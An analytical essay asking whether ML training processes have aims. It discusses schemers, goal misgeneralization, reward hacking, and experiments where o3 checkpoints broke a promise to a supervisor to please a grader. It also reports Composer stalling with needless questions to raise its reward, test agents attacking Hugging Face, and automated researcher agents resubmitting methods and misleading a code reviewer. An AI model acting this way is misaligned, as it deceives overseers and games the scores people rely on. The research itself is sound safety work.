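Some training methods take account of their own effects. MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, looks for starting weights from which a few steps of training will work well on a range of tasks. Suppose a model has a single weight w and will take one step of size 0.1 on one of two tasks, whose losses are 0.5w² and 2.5(w − 2)². A step on the first task covers a tenth of the distance to 0, while a step on the second covers half the distance to 2. The starting weight that gives the lowest average loss after the step is therefore closer to 0 than the one that gives the lowest average loss before it.

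| What the method minimises | Starting w | Sum of the losses now | Sum after one step on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The losses now | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| The losses after the step | 1.21 | 2.28 | 0.98 |

The second method allows a higher loss now to get a lower one later. It can do this because it differentiates through the training step, so its gradient includes the effect of the starting weight on the weight after the step.

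LOLA does something similar with another learner's training. According to *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), each player optimises the return it would get after its opponent took one ordinary gradient step, taking into account its own influence on that step. In the xy game, each ordinary gradient step of size 0.1 increased the squared distance from the origin by 1%. If both players use LOLA and look ahead by a step of the same size, each step reduces it by about 1% instead. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) reports that LOLA found tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating with those who cooperate, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

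LOLA's predictions can also be wrong, because each player assumes that its opponent takes ordinary steps even when the opponent uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each player expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. This assumption is the closest thing to a belief in any update rule discussed so far. The rule represents an end, which is the player's return, and a prediction of how a change would serve that end. But the programmers supply the prediction, and the rule doesn't revise it when the opponent behaves differently.

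### What gradient descent can "notice"

Carlsmith asks whether ordinary gradient descent could find a benefit that depends on a large change to a model. He is concerned about schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power for themselves or other AIs later. Suppose a model is curious only about things within the current episode, and this somewhat lowers its reward. If it wanted to satisfy its curiosity over all time, it might decide to do well in training so that it could pursue that goal afterwards, and it would then earn more reward. Carlsmith asks whether training could extend the model's goal for that reason.

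Gradient descent responds to the effects of tiny changes, so it would need a path of small changes that each raise the reward to turn a model into a schemer. Giving the model a slightly longer time horizon might not lead to scheming at all. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. A tiny change to the man's synapses seems unlikely to make him care mainly about the distant future. Changing a model's goals is harder still if they are mixed up with its habits and skills, because training then can't replace the goals without changing the rest.

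He doesn't think this rules the possibility out. People have poor intuitions about what small steps can reach in a space with billions of dimensions, and some once thought that eyes couldn't have evolved. Part of the machinery for scheming might also develop because it is useful for something else. In a toy model, suppose the extra reward is gk, where g is the strength of a long-term goal and k is how much the model plans around it. When both are 0, the gradient is zero, even though setting both to 1 would earn an extra point. But if k is already 0.2 because planning helps with other tasks, the slope for g is 0.2, so gradient descent strengthens the goal and builds a schemer without having any representation of what a schemer is.

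A language model's training text may describe how developers train language models, so the model could come to represent its own training and predict how an update would change it. Carlsmith assumes that the models he discusses can do this, and doesn't try to prove it. An ordinary update rule, by contrast, works with a gradient, one number for each weight, and these numbers don't describe what the model believes or plans. If a training run ever shows foresight about its own later updates, we would have to ask whether that foresight came from the model.

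### Sorting the cases

The answer to whether training uses effects as means depends on the type of training and on when the effect pays off.

| Type of training | Uses an output's effect on its own score? | Uses effects on later data? | Allows for later updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on fixed data | There is no effect to use | There is no effect to use | No |
| Retraining on data the model influenced | No | No | No |
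| Policy gradient with real outcomes | Yes | Only within the period it gives credit for | No |
| Either kind, inside a loop that selects learners | Yes, by selection | Yes, if the benefit arrives before selection | Only by selecting the results |
| MAML and LOLA | Depends on the objective | Depends on the objective | Yes, for the steps they simulate |

Large commercial systems are harder to classify because they combine several of these methods and people keep choosing between versions of them. Researchers could test a recommender with two simulated audiences. Seeing one kind of article would make the first audience's reactions to other articles easier to predict, and the second audience's harder to predict. If the recommender showed that kind of article more often to the first audience, its training would be using this effect. The effect has to be on reactions to other articles, since otherwise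 the recommender might show more of this kind simply because users had come to like it.

Researchers could compare lines of language models that each train on their own earlier output with lines that train on one another's. Rare words would disappear by chance in both groups. Text should become more predictable in the first group than in the second only if training favours models that make their own future data easier to predict. Hardt's model implies no such difference under plain retraining, but Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that one could appear if the researchers regularly kept the lines with the lowest loss and deleted the rest.

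A test using reinforcement learning could let a language model leave notes in a shared folder that would help it in later episodes but slightly reduce its reward in the current one. In a control run, the program would delete the notes between episodes without telling the model. An ordinary policy gradient should discourage the notes in both runs. If they became more common only in the run that kept them, the training would be using an effect beyond the episode. If the model left notes before any updates, the foresight would come from the model rather than the training.

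## Whether the trained model takes over the training objective

Some people infer the aim of training from the trained model's goal, meaning the outcome the model pursues, if it pursues any. They reason that if a model trained on a reward ends up pursuing reward, training must have aimed at reward and passed that aim on. This inference works only if the written objective determines the model's goal.

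### Training scores behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues argue that the objective doesn't fix the goal, because developers can write the first but not the second. Suppose a trained network searches for whatever behaviour best serves its own goal. Training then works like this:

chosen weights = those whose behaviour scores best on the training objective

behaviour = whatever scores best on the goal those weights contain

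A model's goal affects its score only through the behaviour it leads to, so any goal that leads to good behaviour on the training data will score well. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a developer who rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that wants to reach doors and one that wants to reach red things earn the same reward. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

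Sometimes the data contain enough information to tell two goals apart, even though both goals earn the same reward. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward is for the light. Someone reading a log of the run could tell from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants light will both press it as often as they can, so they will score the same.

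An agent whose goal differs from the training objective can also do well in training because it has a false belief. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to reduce the amount of stuff in the world, and which mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is completely destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that this belief is false.

They expect training to favour simple stand-ins for the objective, because a stand-in takes less computation to follow. For example, a child who dislikes pain has a simple reason to watch where she walks. If she cared only about spreading her genes, she would have to work out that stubbing her toe slightly lowers her chances of reproducing twenty years later.

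### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known early demonstration is from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

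The agent picked up many coins because some were in its path. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% figure might have concluded that the agent sometimes wanted the coin.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the level.

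Langosco and colleagues used a small grid to test whether behavior like running right in CoinRun reflects a goal or just a habit. They applied a calculation by Orseau and colleagues that compares an agent, which pursues a goal, with a device, which follows a fixed rule. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that navigated to where its target used to be was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. The grid was far simpler than CoinRun, but the test shows that a policy can miss the intended target and still fit a goal much better than a fixed rule.

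The CoinRun system also had an actor and a critic, which learned different proxies for the coin from the same reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, moving away from the positions the critic rated highest.

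This can happen in a tiny critic that predicts reward as a × coin + b × end. When present, the coin has an input of 1 and the end has an input of 2, because the end wall fills more of the screen. In training they always appear together and the reward is 1, so the loss is (a + 2b − 1)². Starting from a = 0 and b = 0, gradient descent changes b twice as fast as a and stops at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. The critic then predicts 0.2 for the coin alone and 0.8 for the end alone. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, the loss is already zero, so the critic never changes and its prediction depends only on the coin. Both runs use the same loss, data and update rule, so the difference in what the critic predicts comes from the starting weights. If the developer adds even a few levels with the coin alone and the end alone, only a = 1 and b = 0 fits them all.

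### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

An agent that runs to the right has clearly not taken over the training objective. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that more capable models, which might understand that they get rewards, will not generally start to pursue them directly. He says deep reinforcement learning will not usually produce agents that value reward above everything else. Such a "reward optimizer" would reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward.

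In his view, reward shapes the network, so his robot's routines are about trash. Suppose the robot later learns that a person gives the reward by pressing a button, which the robot could press itself. A robot that cares about trash has a reason not to, because it would foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the trash where it was.

Many people reply that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner agrees, but says that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the agent gets reward only by reaching a target, and the target is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching targets and for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

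Turner's claim has limits, some of which he added later. It covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn which actions work without predicting their results. He expects agents to have some weaker values related to reward. He also said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which is now the usual case.

Critics object that a model-free method can produce a network that does track reward. Suppose one answer is rewarded 80% of the time and another 20%, and these rates occasionally swap. A network without memory keeps giving the same answer after a swap, but one that sees its recent rewards can learn to do better. If those rewards make it 98% likely that its current answer is the better one, the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 49. Each failure multiplies those odds by 4, so after three failures in a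 row they are 64 to 49 and the network should switch. It can do this with its weights fixed. Agents that plan with a model of the world could likewise calculate which actions will bring reward.

This objection refutes the idea that a model-free update rule can never produce a reward-tracking policy, but it doesn't show that such policies are common. In the example, the network has only payoffs to base its actions on, whereas Turner's robot could learn to care about trash.

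People later had another reason to doubt Turner, because language models often engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that developers did not intend. For example, a model might write code that only returns the expected answers to the tests. Turner replied that this is a different phenomenon. A model that exploits a badly specified task need not care about the reward number, just as a student who copies homework need not care about the mark for its own sake. This distinction is correct, but it makes his claim harder to test, because cheating no longer counts as evidence either way. He has also withdrawn one of his arguments, which assumed that agents would form other goals before they knew what reward was, since language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

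### Different motives for the same behaviour

In 2025 Mallen and Shlegeris proposed a way to think about which motives training produces. They ask which patterns of thought lead a model to act in ways that cause training to keep those same patterns. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists three main answers:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake.
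- Schemers want long-term power for some other purpose, and do well in training to get it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happen to score well on the training tasks, such as making tests pass and pleasing the user.

At their best, all three behave identically in training, including hacking the reward when they can, but they may behave very differently afterwards. A kludge that makes tests pass is unlikely to carry out an ambitious plan in a situation unlike its training, while a capable schemer might. The follow-up also acknowledges that the account leaves out the model's own reflection on what it wants, which could turn out to be the main influence on AI motives.

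Because these motives can produce the same ordinary behaviour, researchers have to change what a model believes to tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with checkpoints (copies saved part-way through training) of OpenAI's model o3, taken from a run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other copy, they said the reverse. The researchers used fine-tuning because a capable model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt or recognise a test.

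The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and could finish its task only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even against the wishes of the company's leadership. The documents may also have had effects of their own, because both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than before the fine-tuning. Perhaps so many documents about honesty brought honesty to mind. The comparison between the two copies therefore matters more than either percentage.

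Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style, which had no moral stakes. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints' tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

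They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack rewards. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the work, points out that reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without thinking about the grader, and one that thinks constantly about the grader may still behave well.

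This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make models care about what earns reward, and it counts against a strong reading of Turner's claim. It doesn't refute the claim because, as Højmark and colleagues say, the measurement can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose.

An incident in July 2026 raises the same problem outside a designed experiment. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote the report with help from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

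The finding suggests that agents' beliefs about scoring can drive what they do, even leading to a serious attack. But the agents were taking a test, so passing presumably would not have brought a reward that changed their weights. METR also reports that some of them risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. An agent that wanted only its own high score would have little reason to do that unless it expected help in return. METR relied heavily on AI systems to read the very large records, and says those systems are often unreliable.

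Researchers could find out how often reward itself becomes the goal by extending the method of Højmark and colleagues with a second pair of beliefs. One copy of a model would believe that its developers will delete it after its answers are graded, and the other copy would believe that they will deploy it.

| Motive | If the grader starts to reward something new | If the developers will delete the model after grading |
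|---|---|---|
| Wants reward for its own sake | Does the new thing | Still does what the grader rewards |
| Wants power later | Does the new thing | Has no reason to please the grader |
| Kludge of narrower aims | Mostly keeps its old habits | Mostly keeps its old habits |

Real models may have a mixture of these motives, and a schemer might still please the grader if it expected this to help other AI systems that share its purpose. The researchers would also need to give the model choices like those in Turner's definition, where it can get the reward or finish the task but not both. Testing one model wouldn't be enough to tell how often this happens, so they would have to repeat the tests on many training runs that differ in their tasks, the amount of reinforcement learning and how much the pre-training text says about AI and reward.

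### Keeping the answers and changing the instruction

What a model learns from a rewarded answer also depends on which features of the answer the prompt already accounts for. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to use Spanish and capitals everywhere. They then repeated the training with the same answers but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. When they removed the instruction and asked about other subjects, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead produced answers in Spanish with almost no capitalisation.

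Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. The usual loss fits this explanation. If the model gives Spanish a probability of 0.01 without the instruction, the loss for choosing Spanish is about 4.6, and the gradient pushes up its score for Spanish with a strength of 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.99, the loss is about 0.01 and the push is only 0.01. The model then has almost nothing left to learn about Spanish, but it still has to learn to use capitals.

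The technique also works on reward hacking. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on coding problems whose answers all cheated by returning the value that the visible test expected. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that passed only that test, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than a model trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also did better than it had before training.

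In four of the five cases examined, instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This supports the explanation about surprise. The fifth case fits it less well, because none of the instructions had made the 7-billion-weight model cheat before training, yet they still worked. Small changes of wording can also matter. In a test on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

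Other experiments show that fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behaviour can make it broadly misaligned, for example by making it hostile to people. Tan and colleagues reproduced this with insecure code and with reward hacking, and also found it after training on odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Højmark and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) as further evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misbehaviour on unrelated prompts.

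Tan and colleagues greatly reduced the spread in all three of their cases by telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Perhaps a model trained without this instruction treats the bad code as a sign of what kind of assistant it is, and the instruction supplies another explanation for the code. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on insecure code with this instruction still misbehaved under some other prompts, including harmless ones.

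These experiments don't quite hold the training objective fixed, because a new instruction changes the inputs and therefore the loss at each setting of the weights. They also concern traits such as language and honesty more than goals. But the answers that count as correct stay the same, and the model still learns different things from them under different instructions. The answers alone therefore aren't enough to predict what it will learn.

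### From the model's goal back to the training run

If one objective can lead to several goals, a model's goal is poor evidence that training has an aim. Two runs of the tiny critic used the same loss, data and update rule, but the resulting critics valued different things. If training has an aim, either the two runs had different aims because they started from different weights, or they shared one aim that we can't infer from the critics they produced. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to infer from the original CoinRun agent's behavior that training aimed at the right-hand end of the level.

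Finding that many models pursue reward wouldn't change this conclusion much. They could have picked up the idea from their pre-training text and kept acting on it because trying to meet the grader's criteria scores well on many tasks. We would learn that training tends to strengthen such motives. But we already know from the rising reward that training tends towards high reward, and that evidence is just as good when the model is a kludge.

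Even if training had an aim, the model might not have one. The line-fitting loop returns to its target after a disturbance, but the model it produces only multiplies by 1.75. Even a full intention doesn't necessarily carry over, since a breeder may want to win prizes with dogs that don't care about prizes.

A model's goal is some evidence of what its developers rewarded. If an agent collects coins wherever they are, its reward probably depended on coins or on something that went along with them, because training would have weakened a goal that regularly led to low reward. But the developers could have found out what they rewarded more easily by reading their code.

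## Where training ends and use begins

Every view so far places the aims in either training or inference, so each relies on telling the two apart. This has become harder because a model with fixed weights can learn from the text in its prompt during inference, and AI agents, running inference themselves, now do some of the work of training other models.

### Gradient descent inside a prompt

If a prompt lists some words alongside their translations into an invented code, a language model can often translate the next word without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed one way it could work.

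Most language models are transformers, which use attention layers to move information between tokens. An attention layer gives each token a key, a value and a query. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the other tokens' keys and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches. Standard transformers rescale these weights so that they sum to 1, but linear attention leaves out this step.

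Suppose the prompt contains the two points from the line-fitting loop, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the output at 3. Each point's key is its input, its value is its label, and the query is 3. With a step size of 0.1, linear attention gives:

answer = 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3.0

The first training step took the line model's weight from 0 to 1, and with that weight the model also outputs 3. The two outputs match because the gradient at w = 0, −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2), contains the same products.

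Each additional layer can take another step. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer also subtracts the part of every label that the line now accounts for, so the next layer works on the remaining error.

| Layer | Labels it reads | Amount it adds | Answer so far | Weight after the same number of training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
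| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

The last answer, 5.25, is what the line model gave after three steps of training. But the layers' weights never change, only the numbers attached to the tokens.

We can disturb this process as we disturbed the training loop. Suppose a fault after the first layer sets the labels to −3 and −6 and the answer to 15, the values they would have if w were 5. The next two layers bring the answer to 10.5 and then 8.25, which correspond to weights of 3.5 and 2.75, just as in the loop. But if the fault changes only the answer, the later layers still add 1.5 and 0.75, and the result is 17.25. The layers don't correct this error because none of them reads the answer. On the tendency view, a single run of a frozen network can therefore have an aim in the same minimal sense as training, but it can recover only from some disturbances and only while there are layers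 left.

### From the construction to real language models

The construction shows that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training reaches them, von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on an endless supply of random line-fitting problems with ten inputs each. A single linear attention layer learned weights that matched the construction after a simple rescaling. Its errors also grew like those of gradient descent when the inputs were larger than in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, because they had also learned to transform the inputs. A modified version of gradient descent matched them closely. The agreement was weaker with standard attention.

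Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimisers. The term is a little generous, as "search" is for gradient descent, because the layers compute errors and reduce them but don't compare several candidate answers. The researchers suggest that language models learn in context by similar means, but expect their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that showing what some weights can do is weak evidence about models that learned from ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, one of the construction's matrices would have to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices are nowhere near that sparse. They also gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in a prompt and compared its answers with those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples. Prompting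 and fine-tuning favoured different words. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On a news-sorting task, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512.

Shen and colleagues also tested the effect of order. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever order the examples come in, but a language model's answers can change when someone rearranges the prompt. Variants that process examples in small batches do depend on order, though they found that these depend on it much less than in-context learning does. This is good evidence against a simple equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent. Some smaller part of the network might still run gradient descent, since they tested only a few candidates for that part, and they describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

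A model might instead use the examples to recognise a task it already knows. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers can both retrieve familiar tasks, by weighing the evidence for each, and learn unfamiliar ones, if their training tasks were diverse enough. It reports related internal patterns in 12 pretrained models. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) still lists the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question. The answer matters for the tendency view because a model that picks a known task from a few examples need not be correcting any error.

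### A prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, approach the question without assuming linear attention. In a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to a small network, which first multiplies that output by a set of weights, W. Suppose W is the single number 2, and the attention layer outputs 4 for the last token alone but 6 when the prompt comes before it. With the prompt, the network computes 2 × 6 = 12. Without the prompt, it would get the same result if W were 3, because 3 × 4 = 12. The prompt therefore has the same effect as adding 1 to the weight.

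Dherin and colleagues prove that an exact replacement of this kind exists for full-sized layers too, and give a formula for the smallest such change. In a transformer with ten layers, the two calculations agreed to about six decimal places. But the computer never changes the weights, and the change needed differs from token to token. If another token's attention outputs were 5 without the prompt and 6 with it, W would have to be 2.4. No single new set of weights can therefore replace the prompt exactly, although the researchers found that one fixed change, fitted to up to 100 queries, came close in a small model.

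Dherin and colleagues also write the effect of reading a prompt, token by token, as a series of gradient steps. As they point out, any series of weight changes can take this form if each step may have its own loss, so the form is not strong evidence that inference is a kind of training. Their formula even holds for an untrained network that reads a prompt with no task in it. We can't infer an aim from a loss worked out from the steps afterwards. Their experiments are more informative. On line-fitting tasks, the implied weight changes reduced the error on new points in much the same way as real fine-tuning did, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions.

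### Weights that change in use

In the attention example, the query, 3, multiplies every term, so we can rearrange the sum as 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 3. A program could work out everything before the 3 once, store the result, which is 1, and multiply it by each new query. The stored number is the line model's weight. A system that stores it gives the same answers as one that repeats the whole sum, but only the first has changed a weight during inference.

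Test-time training takes this idea further. Part of the network has its own learning rule and objective, and its weights change as the network processes input. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes whole models this way, as sets of learning problems inside one another that update at different rates. Attention responds to every token, while other parts of a standard transformer stop changing when pre-training ends. On this account, pre-training is in-context learning with the entire training set as the context. The paper concludes that there is no clear border between training and test time, and that the usual distinction arises because what the fast parts learn never reaches the slow ones.

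Their description suggests a good reason to keep the distinction. They note that what a model acquires by test-time training disappears when the context does, and they compare current language models to a patient who can't form new long-term memories. If someone types a 6 for a 4 in a prompt, the mistake affects one conversation, but in a training set it can affect everyone who uses the model. So it helps to ask how long a change lasts and whom it reaches, rather than whether the changed number is called a weight.

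Behrouz and colleagues built a prototype, Hope, whose parts update at different rates. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that, in Google's results, Hope did better than a standard transformer on language modelling and common-sense questions. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said in the article that these results don't solve the problem of forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. He also gave a commercial reason to keep weights fixed: customers want a system that worked yesterday to work today.

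Most chatbots still have fixed weights between releases. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, says that praise in a chat doesn't change them. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* covers a March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, who describe how human experts instead collect new data and rebuild the model.

Some products shorten this cycle. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announces a continual-learning feature for factory vision software, meant for production lines whose conditions change. According to a summary on daily.dev, the company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards, retrains the model on them, and releases a new version every five hours. As a result, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up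 messages.

Composer also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. A simplified example shows how this could increase its reward. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she rejects it, while a question scores 0. If she would keep only 40% of a certain kind of edit, those edits score −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores higher. Cursor says it caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function.

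Each copy of Composer has fixed weights while it answers, so inference and training remain separate operations. But the service as a whole changes in response to its users within hours, and its training responds to how the model's answers affect real people. Whether "Composer" adapts therefore depends on whether the name refers to one version or to the service that keeps replacing it.

### Whether a frozen model adapts

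Kenton and colleagues deny that most trained policies are agents, because a frozen policy normally changes its behaviour only if someone retrains it. In-context learning is an exception. Suppose a coding model has learned that a certain command runs the tests, and someone alters the command so that it deletes the test results instead. Even with fixed weights, the model can run the command once, see what happened, and use another command from then on. It has then adapted, without retraining, to a change in what its actions do.

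In the attention example, changing the second point in the prompt from (2, 4) to (2, 6) changes one layer's output from 3 to 4.2, but that output has no consequences for the model to adapt to. To adapt to consequences, a model needs to act, observe the result and act again.

If we count a training run as adapting, we should also count a frozen model that learns from its mistakes within a session. The coding model's policy is a fixed rule from everything in the context to the next action, so only the context changes during the session. But an update rule is also fixed, and takes the current weights and data to the next weights. If following a fixed rule meant that the coding model doesn't adapt, then training wouldn't adapt either.

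The two kinds of adaptation still respond to different things. The model can react only to what is in its context, and when the session ends it loses whatever it learned that wasn't saved. If its code fails for customers a month later, the frozen model will keep writing code like it until someone retrains it or tells it about the failures. But like the person who reads a sign about thin ice, the model can read a note about the altered command and avoid using that command from the start.

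In-context learning also weakens one defence of the tool view, which is that we can inspect the code of an ordinary update rule and see that it has no beliefs about consequences. When a network learns in context, it follows a rule that is somewhere in its weights and that no programmer wrote. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, training even set the rule's step size. By inspecting the training code, we therefore learn about the outer process but very little about the learning inside the model.

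On Butlin's account, the rule in von Oswald and colleagues' networks has a function but no goal, because the networks learned it from correct answers rather than by reinforcement learning.

### Agents that train other models

Using trained models to train new ones also challenges the distinction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly models have learned to do some of this work. In 2024, AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data about 20% of the time, and fifteen months later they had mastered that benchmark. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sketches several futures and sees itself heading for the one where AI makes work much more efficient while people keep control of its direction, and that checking code has become the bottleneck for Anthropic's human staff.

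*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system in which agents make most of the choices. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including flattery and deception, a team of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to train a small model to behave better. Each agent read the other agents' results and a survey of earlier research, ranked some candidate methods, and wrote up its choice. Once an automated reviewer had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agent then began again in a new session, with notes on what it had already tried.

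People chose the ten behaviours, the benchmarks, the rules and the score. The score is the geometric mean of the shares of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark. With two benchmarks, a method that achieves 40% on both scores 0.4, while one that achieves 90% on one and 10% on the other scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A method that makes no improvement on even one benchmark scores 0. The agents chose nearly everything else, including the loss and the data.

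The methods improved all ten behaviours on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven behaviours the researchers had made proposals for. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. In 30 further runs, agents that started from one of the human ideas did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

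In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, but couldn't propose new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated test that covers only the ten behaviours. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72%. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

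### Does the pipeline have an aim?

A pipeline of this kind does things that an update rule can't. Its agents compare possible changes before making one, and on two of the ten behaviours they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation once that worked better. The search also continues towards the same score as each session ends and another replaces it. Similarly, people say that a company has a goal when it keeps to a plan while its employees come and go. So there is a reasonable case that a training process with agents in it has an aim, perhaps even an intention, that gradient descent alone lacks.

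The opposing argument starts from the gradient step, which is the same arithmetic whichever people or agents set it up. On this view, their aims do not become aims of the training itself, and a description of the pipeline should say who has which aim. The people want a safer model, the agents pursue the score in their instructions, and the update rule has no aim.

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which supports such a list. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. This can improve the agent's ranking without improving the model. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules, although the monitor that checks the code also runs on Claude Opus 4.8. If the whole pipeline had one aim, its parts were not all working towards it. But companies also have employees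 who cheat, and the pipeline had ways of catching cheating, so a small amount of it can't show that the whole has no aim.

I find it hard to object to the oven comparison as far as it goes, but it settles only where the aim isn't.

A pipeline might have an aim even though its update rule has none, just as a bakery might have an aim that its oven lacks. Chen and colleagues' pipeline adapts to the results of its methods, so by Kenton and colleagues' test it has a good claim to be an agent. Whether its aim is more than the aims of its members depends on how it behaves when those members change.

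### Facts that would decide it

Researchers could replace the score with one that rewards flattery, tell the agents, and see what the pipeline does.

| What happens after the change | Where the aim most likely lies |
|---|---|
| The agents start training for flattery | With the people who set the score |
| The agents go on training for honesty, but other models in their place do not | With those particular agents |
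| The pipeline keeps returning to honesty whichever agents run it, though none of them prefers it | With the arrangement as a whole |

The last result could also come from leftover material, such as old notes that recommend methods for reducing flattery. The researchers could check by deleting the notes. If the pipeline then trained for flattery, the notes would fully explain the result. If it rebuilt the notes and went back to training for honesty, it would be correcting its own course, and a list of what each member wants would not fully explain its behavior.

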